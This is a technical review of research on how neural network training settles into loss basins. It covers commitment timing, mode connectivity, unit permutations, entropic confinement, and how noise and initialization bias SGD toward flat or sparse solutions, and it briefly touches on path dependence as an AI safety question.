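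Copies made later in training have fewer steps left to separate, which could make any network look stable toward the end. Frankle and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by giving every pair a full-length training run with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original test. A falling learning rate can't explain the early commitment either, because ResNet-20 became stable at step 2,000 and its learning rate stayed at its initial value until step 32,000.

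Two solutions can lie in the same basin even if there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them. For example, the loss (x² + y² − 1)² is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the center, where the loss is 1, but a path along the circle stays at zero. Frankle and colleagues expect curved low-loss paths to connect all the networks they examined. Their test therefore detects when a run has committed to a region where the loss stays low along straight lines, which may be only part of a larger connected valley.

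This kind of commitment still matters in practice for pruned networks, which have had most of their weights removed. Frankle and colleagues pruned a trained VGG-16 to 1.5% of its weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained it again. The retrained network was 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the full network. Across their experiments, the sparsest networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable to SGD noise. Resetting the weights to their values from early in training, rather than their initial values, made the pruned networks both stable and accurate.

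### Changing a single weight

The two copies in that test receive different noise at every step, so the test can't show how small a difference is enough to separate them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise in *The Butterfly Effect* by training two copies with the same data order, the same image changes and deterministic computation, so that the copies stayed identical unless something disturbed one of them. They then changed the weights of one copy once, at a chosen step and by a chosen amount.

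For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change at the start of training equal to 0.01% of the size of the initial weights led to a large loss barrier between the trained copies. Even changing a single weight, by less than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces, was enough. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. After 50% of training, only changes as large as 10% of the size of the initial weights produced a barrier.

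The direction of the change mattered less than its timing. Kwok and colleagues tested changes along the gradient of a random batch and in random directions. The networks were less sensitive to changes in random directions, but at the start of training both kinds of change led to high barriers.

A tiny difference between two runs can grow even without noise. On the function g from the discussion of saddles, runs that start at y = 0.000001 and y = −0.000001 end at opposite minima. In general, each step multiplies a small difference between two runs by about 1 − ηh along a direction of curvature h, so the difference grows if h is negative or ηh is greater than 2.

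If this factor stayed the same throughout training, the distance between the copies would grow exponentially, and larger initial changes would lead to proportionally larger distances. But Kwok and colleagues found that the distance did not grow exponentially, and that its growth looked nearly the same for all sizes of the initial change. The calculation therefore explains how copies can begin to separate, but not how far apart they end up.

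Besides measuring distance and loss barriers, Kwok and colleagues compared the outputs of the copies' last main block of layers on the same images. Earlier and larger changes made these outputs differ more, and larger differences tended to accompany higher barriers. Reordering one copy's hidden units to match the other's did not lower the barriers.

Training was more stable with a wider and shallower network or with a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from a low value. Combining the two increased stability further but did not remove the barriers that followed a change at the start of training. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how batch size and weight decay affect stability.

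### Commitment in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on a new task. Because all fine-tuning runs start from the same pre-trained weights, they might already be committed to a basin, and for image networks this was largely true. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from the final pre-trained checkpoint, changes of up to 1% of the size of the initial weights led to barriers of 0.00. Fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 gave barriers of at most 0.01. Fine-tuning was much less stable when it started from a very early pre-trained checkpoint.

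The two copies ended far apart even without a barrier between them. In the first of these experiments, the distance between their final weights was 39.4 after a change of 0.001% and 40.4 after a change of 1%. Networks can therefore move far apart and stay in the same low-loss region.

Longer pre-training did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model MultiBERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps. On QNLI and RTE, two tasks about the relationship between pairs of texts, the last checkpoint led to the highest barriers. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted its pre-training data. But less commitment to a basin did not mean worse results on QNLI, where the last checkpoint also led to the highest accuracy, 91% compared with 84% from the earliest.

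They found that longer pre-training also made OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter language model, less stable when they fine-tuned it on math word problems. Distance and barriers were related in the image networks but showed little or no relationship in the fine-tuned language models. Each setting had two runs, so these results are better evidence that exceptions exist than of how common those exceptions are.

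### Different standards of commitment

The three experiments use different standards, so their commitment times are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Difference between the runs | Sign of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | When SGD switches to full-batch descent | The endpoints misclassify similar test images |
| Frankle and colleagues | All sampling noise after the checkpoint | The error stays low on the line between the endpoints |
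| Kwok and colleagues | One change to the weights, of known size | The loss stays low on the line between the endpoints |

On MNIST, these standards seem to give different results. LeNet was stable from the start in the straight-line test, while the small network of Yang and colleagues moved between valleys for part of its training. The two studies used different networks, training methods and measures. Error along the line between the LeNet copies rose by less than one percentage point, below the 2-point threshold for a barrier. Two networks with nearly equal accuracy can still misclassify different images, and Jaccard similarity would detect that difference.

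The branching method follows one run to show when it last changed basin, and compares two copies to show whether the same checkpoint can lead to different basins. In the running example at temperature 0.05, a run in the shallow basin takes about 1,150 steps on average to escape. If training ends after 500 more steps, the run has about a 65% chance of staying there, and if it does, someone who followed only that run would call it frozen. But two copies started from the same point would end in the same basin only about 54% of the time, ignoring returns from the deep basin.

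Commitment also depends on the size of the disturbance. To compare their method with ordinary noise, Kwok and colleagues made one change, scaled to the difference a single independent SGD step would make. The resulting barriers were a lower bound on those between copies trained with different noise at every later step. A network can therefore reach the same basin despite one noisy step, but a different basin if the noise differs for the rest of training.

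## How separate the basins are, and how differently their networks behave

The straight-line test in the previous section can find a barrier between two networks even if a curved path of low loss connects them. In 2018, two research groups independently found simple curves of low loss connecting image networks trained from different random weights.

### Curved paths between independent solutions

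In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues trained ten networks of each of several designs. To connect two networks, they placed a few points on the straight line between the networks' weights and moved each point downhill. The points could move only at right angles to the path, so they couldn't slide along it into the minima. Where the loss between neighboring points was still too high, the method added more points.

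| Network | Dataset | Training loss at the minima | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the minima | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
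| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so most of these barriers are very low. The exception in the table is ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, where the loss on the path rose to seven times its value at the minima. All of these barriers are upper limits, because the search may have missed paths with lower loss.

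In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) used a simpler path of two straight segments that meet at a bend. They trained the position of the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path and taking a gradient step to lower the loss there.

In the circular valley from the previous section, the loss reaches 1 along the straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), but never exceeds 0.17 along a path that bends at (0, 1.19).

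Test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90%, the level of random guessing, along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, but training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the curved paths between them.

The networks along such a path don't all compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of the path with those of a network 40% of the way along it, and this lowered the error as much as averaging the predictions of the two endpoints did. Averaging would not have helped if the endpoint and the intermediate network made the same mistakes.

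There are also many such paths. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found paths whose bends were 29.6 apart, more than half the distance of 50 between the networks themselves. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found low-loss regions with several dimensions that connect many independently trained networks.

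### Reordering the hidden units

Some barriers on straight lines exist only because two networks store the same features in a different order. Consider a network with two ReLU units:

a₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ · ReLU(w₂x)

With a₁ = a₂ = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the network computes |x|. Swapping the two units gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, which also computes |x|. But halfway between these settings, both w₁ and w₂ are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

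A third unit is enough to connect the two settings by a path along which the network always computes |x|, so the loss never rises. While the third unit's outgoing weight is 0, its incoming weight can change to −1 without affecting the output. Its outgoing weight can then rise gradually as the second unit's falls to 0, because the two units now compute the same thing. The second unit can then change its incoming weight to 1 and replace the first in the same way. Finally, the first unit changes its incoming weight to −1 and replaces the third. Draxler and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why barriers shrink in larger networks, which have more spare units.

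A layer with m units has m! orderings, and every ordering gives the same function. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3498 equivalent weight settings for a network with three layers of 512 units and 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Each minimum therefore has so many copies that two runs will almost never end near the same one by chance.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that these copies account for nearly all the barriers. They expect that, if networks are wide enough, reordering the units of almost any SGD solution can remove the rise in loss along the straight line to another solution.

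Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by reordering the units of one network to bring its weights as close as possible to those of another. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is NP-hard, so they reordered one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, which usually took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The reordering removed the barrier on MNIST, and also between ResNets on CIFAR-10 if the networks were several times wider than usual. At the standard width, a barrier remained. On ImageNet, the reordering lowered the barrier by 67%.

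A remaining barrier doesn't refute the conjecture, because the method might have missed a better ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight low-loss line. SGD didn't produce these solutions, so they don't refute the conjecture either, but they show that its truth depends on which solutions SGD tends to find.

Later work has both supported and limited the conjecture:

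- *Where reordering provably helps.* *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies networks without nonlinear units whose weight matrices are square and invertible. The zero-loss solutions form separate pieces, because a matrix can't change the sign of its determinant along a continuous path without becoming non-invertible. Swapping two hidden units flips the sign, so reordering connects the pieces.
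- *Learning rate.* *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports notable barriers between convolutional networks even after reordering, and suggests that SGD with a large learning rate finds solutions that really are different.
- *Width.* In two-layer ReLU networks that learn from the outputs of another network, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds that the barrier after reordering follows a "double descent" as width grows, so a wider network doesn't always have a lower barrier.
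- *More than two networks.* *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns pairs. An ordering that connects network A to B may fail to connect A to C, although barriers among three networks did fall with width.

Part of the remaining barrier may come from averaging the weights. *REPAIR* (2022) found that in a network with averaged weights, the hidden units' activity varies less across images in deeper layers, until the deepest units respond almost identically to every image. If this contributes to the barrier, then a barrier on the line between two networks doesn't always mean that they learned different features.

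Making the units distinguishable, for example by fixing some of their weights at random values, can lead independent runs to put each feature in the same unit, but only some methods of doing this work. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. The inputs to a layer usually vary in far fewer directions than the layer has inputs. A unit that receives no input from one pixel can often get the same information from correlated pixels, so the units remain interchangeable on real data. Runs agree on an assignment only if putting a feature in the wrong unit requires much larger weights.

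### How noise can confine a run without a loss barrier

Low barriers make early commitment harder to explain. If only the height of the barrier mattered, a noisy run could easily wander along the low-loss paths from one solution to another, but networks seldom do this in practice. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, propose that changes in curvature along the paths hold runs back. They illustrate this with a valley whose loss is

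V(x, y) = g(y) · x²/2

The floor lies at x = 0 and has zero loss for every y, so gradient flow never moves along it. Noise at temperature T keeps x away from zero, with a variance of T/g(y). The slope in the y direction is g′(y)x²/2, which averages to

T · g′(y)/(2g(y))

The run therefore drifts toward lower curvature, as if the floor had a loss of (T/2) · ln g(y). (The paper's formula omits the factor of 1/2, but the direction of the drift is the same.) Physicists call this an entropic force because it pushes toward regions with more room rather than lower energy.

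In the long run, the density along the floor is proportional to 1/√g(y). Doubling the curvature in one direction lowers the density by a factor of only 1.4, but doubling it in 100 directions at once lowers it by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. In that case, the force could push a run to a point where the loss is as much as 35T higher.

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in Wide ResNet-16-4 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They connected pairs of trained networks with Draxler and colleagues' method and measured the Hessian along the paths. The loss on the paths was no higher than at the ends, and often lower, but the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue both rose sharply toward the middle.

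They then started SGD at points along one path, with η = 0.02 and B = 16, and moved the network back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to an endpoint, even though the loss rose slightly as they neared it. The drift was faster with smaller batches or higher learning rates. The effect of batch size is good evidence that noise causes the drift, because the push toward flatness at the edge of stability occurs even without sampling noise.

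The time to return seemed to grow exponentially with the batch size, whereas in the simple valley it would grow only in proportion to it. The slight climb near the endpoint may explain the difference, since the time noise takes to carry a run uphill grows exponentially as the noise weakens.

A second experiment repeated Frankle and colleagues' shared-checkpoint test with ResNet-20 and also measured curvature on the straight line between the copies. As the copies shared more of their training, the loss barrier soon disappeared, but a bump in curvature lasted longer. Results for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 were similar. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that loss barriers matter most early in training and entropic barriers later. But they compare the two by dividing the highest value on the line by the lowest, which doesn't measure how strongly each barrier impedes training.

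Entropic forces also may not block every path. Without the regular correction, SGD left the path in other directions. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that many low-loss paths exist and that their search methods may favor certain kinds, so some paths could have no bump in curvature.

### Same accuracy, different strategies

Which basin a run ends in matters only if networks in different basins behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested for such differences with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random initial weights of the small output layer.

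On new examples of the same kind, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks agreed on 93% of answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the networks.

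The networks' results were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. Most of the variation was in the sixth, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and the training data did little to favor one strategy over another.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many equally attractive local minima. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) took the five best and five worst of the same networks on the word-overlap part of HANS and measured the ordinary MNLI loss along the lines between them. The loss stayed low between networks in the same group, but lines between the groups crossed a barrier.

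Juneja and colleagues then sorted the networks into clusters using only these barriers. Cluster membership predicted the HANS results much better than sharpness did. Networks in the larger cluster responded to sentence structure but could be misled by it, while those in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. They found similar clusters in a task about duplicate questions and another about grammar.

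The clusters also seemed to trap training runs. On the duplicate-question task, networks near the edge of the weaker cluster sometimes drifted toward the better one, but those near its center became more firmly separated from it as training continued. This suggests one could sometimes predict a network's strategy before training ends.

The match between basin and strategy isn't perfect. The clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary examples, and behavior varied within a cluster. Juneja and colleagues found points between two networks that relied on word overlap where the HANS loss was clearly lower than at either network, so the basin contained better solutions than those SGD had reached.

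*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) traced the difference between the two groups to BERT's later layers. Comparing the models' internal activity on ordinary MNLI examples distinguished the groups without using HANS.

The training program, like the random seed, can affect how a network behaves. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), BERT-base scored about 84% on MNLI with either of two training programs, but its average on HANS was 54% with one and 69% with the other. A larger version of BERT had higher HANS averages, 72% and 78%, and a smaller gap between the programs.

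BERT-base has only 110 million parameters, so we can't tell from these results how much the seed matters in today's far larger models. In the more recent fine-tuning experiments described in the previous section, Kwok and colleagues found barriers between copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model. They didn't compare the copies' strategies, so it remains open whether the copies would also respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

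### High and low path dependence

AI safety researchers discuss these questions in terms of path dependence. They want to know whether a property found in a half-trained model, such as honesty, will last until the end of training, and whether another developer who follows nearly the same recipe will get a model with the same property.

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
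| Runs with different seeds | Can end with different strategies | End with nearly the same strategy |
| A check halfway through training | Likely to hold for the final model | May fail, because later training can replace what the network has learned |
| An early intervention | Likely to last | Likely to wash out |
| Predicting the final model | Requires knowing what the network learns first | May need only a fixed rule, such as a Bayesian prior updated on the data |

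High path dependence would make early checks and interventions more useful but results harder to reproduce.

The rows of the table can vary independently. For example, if every run learned the same strategy early and kept it, both a check halfway through training and a comparison with another run would predict the final model. Path dependence can also vary by property. In the BERT networks, it is low for ordinary accuracy but high for how they handle word overlap.

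An intervention can change the outcome of training even when results are similar across seeds, because random seeds only sample the starts that ordinary training is likely to use. Suppose the starting points in the running example follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Only about one start in 10¹⁹ lies in the basin of the deep minimum, so under gradient flow practically every run ends in the shallow one. But if an engineer adds x/2 to the loss for the first 40 steps at η = 0.1, practically every run crosses the border and ends in the deep minimum, even after the extra term is removed.

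In a large network, an outcome that only one random start in 10¹⁵ would produce may still be easy to cause on purpose, because specifying it takes only about 50 bits of information and an intervention can push millions of weights in chosen directions. Some researchers would still call this low path dependence because the path makes no difference in ordinary training, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Agreement between seeds is enough to predict the result of another ordinary run, but testing whether an intervention would last requires an experiment that changes the training.

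The random-label experiment by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, is such a test. Early training on random labels greatly lowered final test accuracy with plain SGD but hardly lowered it with momentum. Whether the effect of an early intervention lasts can therefore depend on the training method that follows.

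## Which solution is chosen along a connected valley of equally good ones

All solutions along a connected valley floor have the same loss and no barrier separates them, so depth and escape times can't explain where a run ends. The starting point and the noise still affect where it ends, as a model with two weights shows.

### A valley with two weights

The model's output is the product of its weights u and v. Its target y is 1 on average, and the loss on one example is

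(uv − y)²/2

If y is always 1, every point on the curve uv = 1 is a global minimum. The Hessian there has eigenvalue 0 along the curve and u² + v² across it. The flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the largest eigenvalue is 2.

Let r = uv − y be the error. Gradient flow changes u at the rate −rv and v at the rate −ru, so u² and v² both change at the rate −2ruv, and u² − v² stays constant. A run that starts at (2, 0.1) keeps this difference at 3.99 and ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The largest eigenvalue there is √(3.99² + 4) ≈ 4.46, more than twice the lowest possible value.

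A step of finite length replaces u by u − ηrv and v by v − ηru. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) · (u² − v²)

This holds exactly for any η and r. Without noise, r soon shrinks to zero and the factor becomes 1. At η = 0.01, the whole run from (2, 0.1) lowers the difference by less than 0.1%, so noiseless descent stops far from the flattest minimum.

If y is instead 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average target is still 1, but the error is about 1 or −1 at every step, even on the valley floor. Each step multiplies the difference by about 0.9999. The largest eigenvalue falls from 4.46 to about 2.5 after 10,000 steps and 2.07 after 20,000. The learning rate is far below the stability limit of 2/4.46 ≈ 0.45, so instability does not cause this fall.

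The drift occurs because the noise affects the smaller weight more. Each step changes both u² and v² by −2ηruv, but it also adds η²r²v² to u² and η²r²u² to v². The gradient then pulls the product back toward 1, which hardly changes the difference between u² and v².

### How the starting scale affects the solution

All points on the curve uv = 1 give the same predictions. In a diagonal linear network, each input feature has its own pair of weights, and the output is the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ over all features, which is a linear function with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. When there are more features than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the training data but give different predictions on new examples.

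*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) derives which of these solutions gradient flow reaches. It writes each coefficient as w₊² − w₋², which is the same model as uv with u = w₊ + w₋ and v = w₊ − w₋. Both weights start at α, so the network initially outputs zero. The conserved quantity u² − v² equals 4w₊w₋, so it stays at its initial value of 4α².

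Gradient flow makes one weight of each pair grow and the other shrink, both at a rate proportional to their own size. With a single training example, this leads to

βᵢ = 2α² · sinh(νxᵢ)

where ν is the same for all inputs and changes until the network fits the example. For inputs (2, 1) and target 2, the results are:

| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
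| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| Toward zero | 1 | 0 |

When α is large, the weights barely need to change, sinh is nearly linear, and the coefficients are proportional to the inputs. This solution has the smallest sum of squares. When α is small, the coefficients must grow exponentially from near zero, and the one with the larger input outgrows the other. This gives the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse, meaning most coefficients are zero.

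For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the fitting solution that minimizes the sum over i of α²q(βᵢ/α²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

This function behaves like z²/4 for small z and like |z|·ln|z| for large z, which gives the two extremes in the table, called the kernel regime and the rich regime.

The difference matters when only a few inputs are relevant. If r of d coefficients are nonzero, the sparse solution needs on the order of r·log d examples to predict well, while the small-norm solution needs on the order of d. But a small α slows training, because it starts the weights near zero, which is a saddle point.

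For some problems α must be extremely small. If the inputs in the example were (1.1, 1) and the target 1.1, lowering β₂ to 0.1 would require α ≈ 0.000005, because the two coefficients would grow at almost the same rate. Woodworth and colleagues found that networks with three or more layers approach the sparse solution at much larger scales. They also found that standard starting weights for deep nonlinear networks lie close to the edge of the kernel regime.

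The balance between a unit's two initial weights also affects which solution is chosen. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) measures the imbalance by a number s between −1 and 1 and finds that α/(1 − s²) controls the transition between the regimes, so a strongly unbalanced start acts like a larger scale α.

### What sampling noise adds

In a diagonal linear network, an SGD step on an example with error r multiplies w₊w₋ by 1 − η²r²xᵢ², much as in the two-weight model. Full-batch gradient descent multiplies it by a similar factor, with rxᵢ replaced by its average over all examples. Positive and negative terms partly cancel in this average, so the product shrinks less.

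Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved a corresponding result for an SDE whose noise variance is proportional to the loss. Let M(t) be the mean squared error on the training data at time t, and mᵢ the mean square of input i. If the learning rate is low enough, then with high probability the run reaches zero loss, at the solution gradient flow would have reached from the smaller starting scale

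α · exp(−(ηmᵢ/2) · ∫M(t)dt)

The integral runs over the whole of training, so a run whose error falls more slowly ends at a sparser solution.

Pesme and colleagues tested this with 40 examples, 100 inputs and five nonzero coefficients. They ran SGD from α = 0.01, computed the smaller scale from the errors along the run, and started full-batch gradient descent from that scale. Gradient descent converged to the same point as SGD. This is strong evidence for the formula, because the test used real SGD steps instead of the SDE. Across a range of starting scales, SGD also reached solutions with lower error on new data than gradient descent did.

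SGD's solution generalizes better only when the true coefficients are sparse, although Pesme and colleagues say it always does. If the true coefficients in the two-input example were (0.8, 0.4), a push toward (1, 0) would make predictions worse.

The sampling noise disappears as the network fits the data, which limits the total drift. Adding random noise to the labels during training keeps the drift going. In the formula, this noise adds its variance to M(t), so the effective starting scale keeps shrinking as long as the noise lasts. Too much noise can slow training or prevent convergence.

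Pesme and colleagues' theorem requires a low learning rate. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) instead let the number of inputs d grow. They study SGD that draws a new Gaussian example at every step. Over a number of steps proportional to d, the Hessian's trace divided by d and the loss follow curves that become deterministic as d grows, even at learning rates too high for convergence. Solving a partial differential equation gives these curves without a training run.

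They also prove that, with a suitable starting point and a learning rate below a fixed threshold, the SDE in their theory converges to zero loss exponentially fast with high probability. If every input varies, only the true coefficients give zero loss on fresh data, so zero-loss solutions can differ only in how they split each coefficient between its two weights. This split affects the Hessian's trace but not the predictions. In their simulations, the loss sometimes rose sharply while the trace fell substantially.

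### The general drift under label noise

The drift in the two-weight model is an example of a more general effect. Suppose a network with one output is trained with squared error and fits the average target for every input, and each label has fresh noise of variance s². The earlier link between noise and curvature then implies that the gradient noise of a batch of size B has covariance s²H/B, where H is the Hessian.

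In a direction with curvature h, the noise variance is thus s²h/B. By the formula of Mandt and colleagues from the first section, the variance of the run's position settles at ηs²/(2B), which doesn't depend on h. The jitter raises the average loss by half the curvature times this variance in each direction, for a total of

(ηs²/(4B)) · tr H

The run drifts along the valley floor as if this were an additional loss, so it moves toward solutions with a smaller trace. For the two-weight model, this predicts that u² − v² shrinks by a fraction η²s² per step, which matches the exact calculation. The drift per step is proportional to η², so moving along the valley takes on the order of 1/η² steps, while descending into it takes only on the order of 1/η.

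Blanc, Gupta and colleagues first described this effect in 2020. As Pesme and colleagues summarize it, label noise acts as a penalty on the average squared gradient of the network's output, which equals tr H on the valley floor. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) developed a general framework for SGD's motion after it reaches zero loss, and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved that label noise favors flat global minima.

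In a diagonal linear network, the trace is the sum of mᵢ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²), and for given coefficients its lowest value is the sum of 2mᵢ|βᵢ|. If all inputs have the same mean square, persistent label noise therefore favors the same sparse solution as a tiny starting scale. If they don't, the solutions can differ. In the example with inputs (2, 1), a tiny starting scale leads to (1, 0), where the trace is at least 8, while label noise favors (0, 2), where it can be as low as 4.

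This drift stops once the errors vanish, as they eventually do when a network memorizes a fixed dataset, including its wrong labels. In a single pass over a large text collection, the next word is always partly unpredictable, so the noise persists.

### When noise favors sharper solutions

The derivation above assumes a single output. With several outputs, Xu and colleagues show that label noise can also drive SGD toward sharper solutions. They study a linear network with any number of layers, trained with squared error on the outputs of a linear function plus noise. Instead of following SGD step by step, they look for the minima of a modified loss,

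L(θ) + (η/4) · average squared length of the batch gradient

When the model has one output, the second term on the valley floor equals the additional loss derived above. When it has several, the second term weights each output's squared gradient by the variance of that output's label noise, while the trace of the Hessian weights all outputs equally. Minimizing the second term therefore may not minimize the trace, and vice versa.

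An example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained to copy its inputs, which each have variance 1. Hidden unit k receives input k with weight aₖ and passes it to output k with weight 1/aₖ. All other weights are zero but free to change. The flattest solution has a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a Hessian trace of 8, and training with equal label noise on both outputs selects it.

If the noise variance is 1 on the first output and 100 on the second, the modified loss instead selects a₁ ≈ 0.38 and a₂ ≈ 1.19, with a trace of 18.7. Noise on the second output perturbs every weight leading to it, including the one from the first hidden unit, in proportion to that unit's activity. A smaller a₁ reduces this perturbation, but the first unit must then have an outgoing weight of about 2.7. That weight makes the loss sharper but adds little gradient noise, because the first output has little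 label noise.

Xu and colleagues prove that, as the learning rate goes to zero, all minima of the modified loss have the same Hessian eigenvalues. Training therefore reaches the same final sharpness whether the starting weights are flatter or sharper than that. The Hessian's trace is as small as possible only if the noise is equal and uncorrelated across outputs, and it can grow without limit as the noise becomes more unequal.

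The modified loss comes from an expansion for low learning rates that assumes fairly stable training. The result therefore doesn't cover the edge of stability, and the paper acknowledges that high learning rates could suppress the preference for sharpness. The theory also identifies only where the drift ends, not the path it takes or how long it lasts.

To test whether real SGD behaves this way, Xu and colleagues trained linear networks, small ReLU networks, a recurrent network and a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models). More unequal noise led to a larger trace in all of them, with both squared error and cross-entropy. The trace levelled off when the noise was extremely unequal, which they attribute to limited training time. In the linear network, switching to batches of 1,000 stopped the trace from rising, as expected if sampling noise causes the rise.

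These tests used artificial label noise, which was often very strong. In the settings Xu and colleagues describe, the unequal noise was also weaker in total, because they created it by reducing the noise on some outputs. Total noise doesn't affect the final sharpness in the linear theory, but it might in nonlinear networks. Xu and colleagues suggest that language models could show the same effect, because words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but they didn't test this on a real language model.

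### The rescaling objection

Many researchers care about flatness because they expect flat minima to generalize better. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in 2017 that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the Hessian but not the network's function. Moving along the curve uv = 1 is a simple example. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the Hessian's trace can become arbitrarily large under a broad class of such symmetries.

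The sharpness of a single weight setting can't determine how well the function it computes generalizes. SGD can still move toward flatter settings, but this affects predictions only if the move also changes the function, as it can in a diagonal linear network.

One response is to compare functions by the flattest setting that represents each. For a diagonal linear network whose inputs have equal mean squares, this measure is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which rescaling can't change. Another is to define a sharpness measure that rescaling leaves unchanged. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use

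tr(G⁻¹H)

where G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Rescaling transforms G and H in the same way, so the effects cancel. Jang and colleagues had proposed a related measure in 2022.

Ahmed and colleagues claim that SGD favors minima where this measure is small. Their proof rests on four main assumptions:

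- The loss is smooth, and G is invertible near every minimum.
- Every local minimum has zero training loss.
- The gradient noise at a minimum has covariance (η/B)·G.
- Barriers of at least some fixed height separate the minima.

The first and last assumptions rule out connected valleys. Moving along uv = 1 doesn't change any prediction, so G is zero in that direction and has no inverse. The first three assumptions also contradict each other, because gradient noise vanishes at zero training loss and the third assumption then requires G to be zero.

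The argument has other problems. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a basin's probability under their theory depends only on H, and that they inserted G by rewriting the formula. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss also falls as the measure rises, but they conclude the opposite. And if a network's predicted probabilities match the data, G equals H, so the measure equals the number of parameters, which is the same at every minimum.

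### Whether flatness predicts test accuracy

Early support for a link between flatness and generalization came from Keskar and colleagues, who reported in 2016 that large batches tend to lead to sharper minima and worse test accuracy than small ones. Ahmed and colleagues varied the batch size on two datasets, with η = 0.01 and three runs per setting:

| Dataset | Batch size | Trace of the Hessian | Test accuracy |
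|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 299 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 826 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 1,659 | 76.6% |

On MNIST, flatter solutions were more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the middle batch size produced the most accurate solution, although that solution's trace was almost three times that of the one from the smallest batch size.

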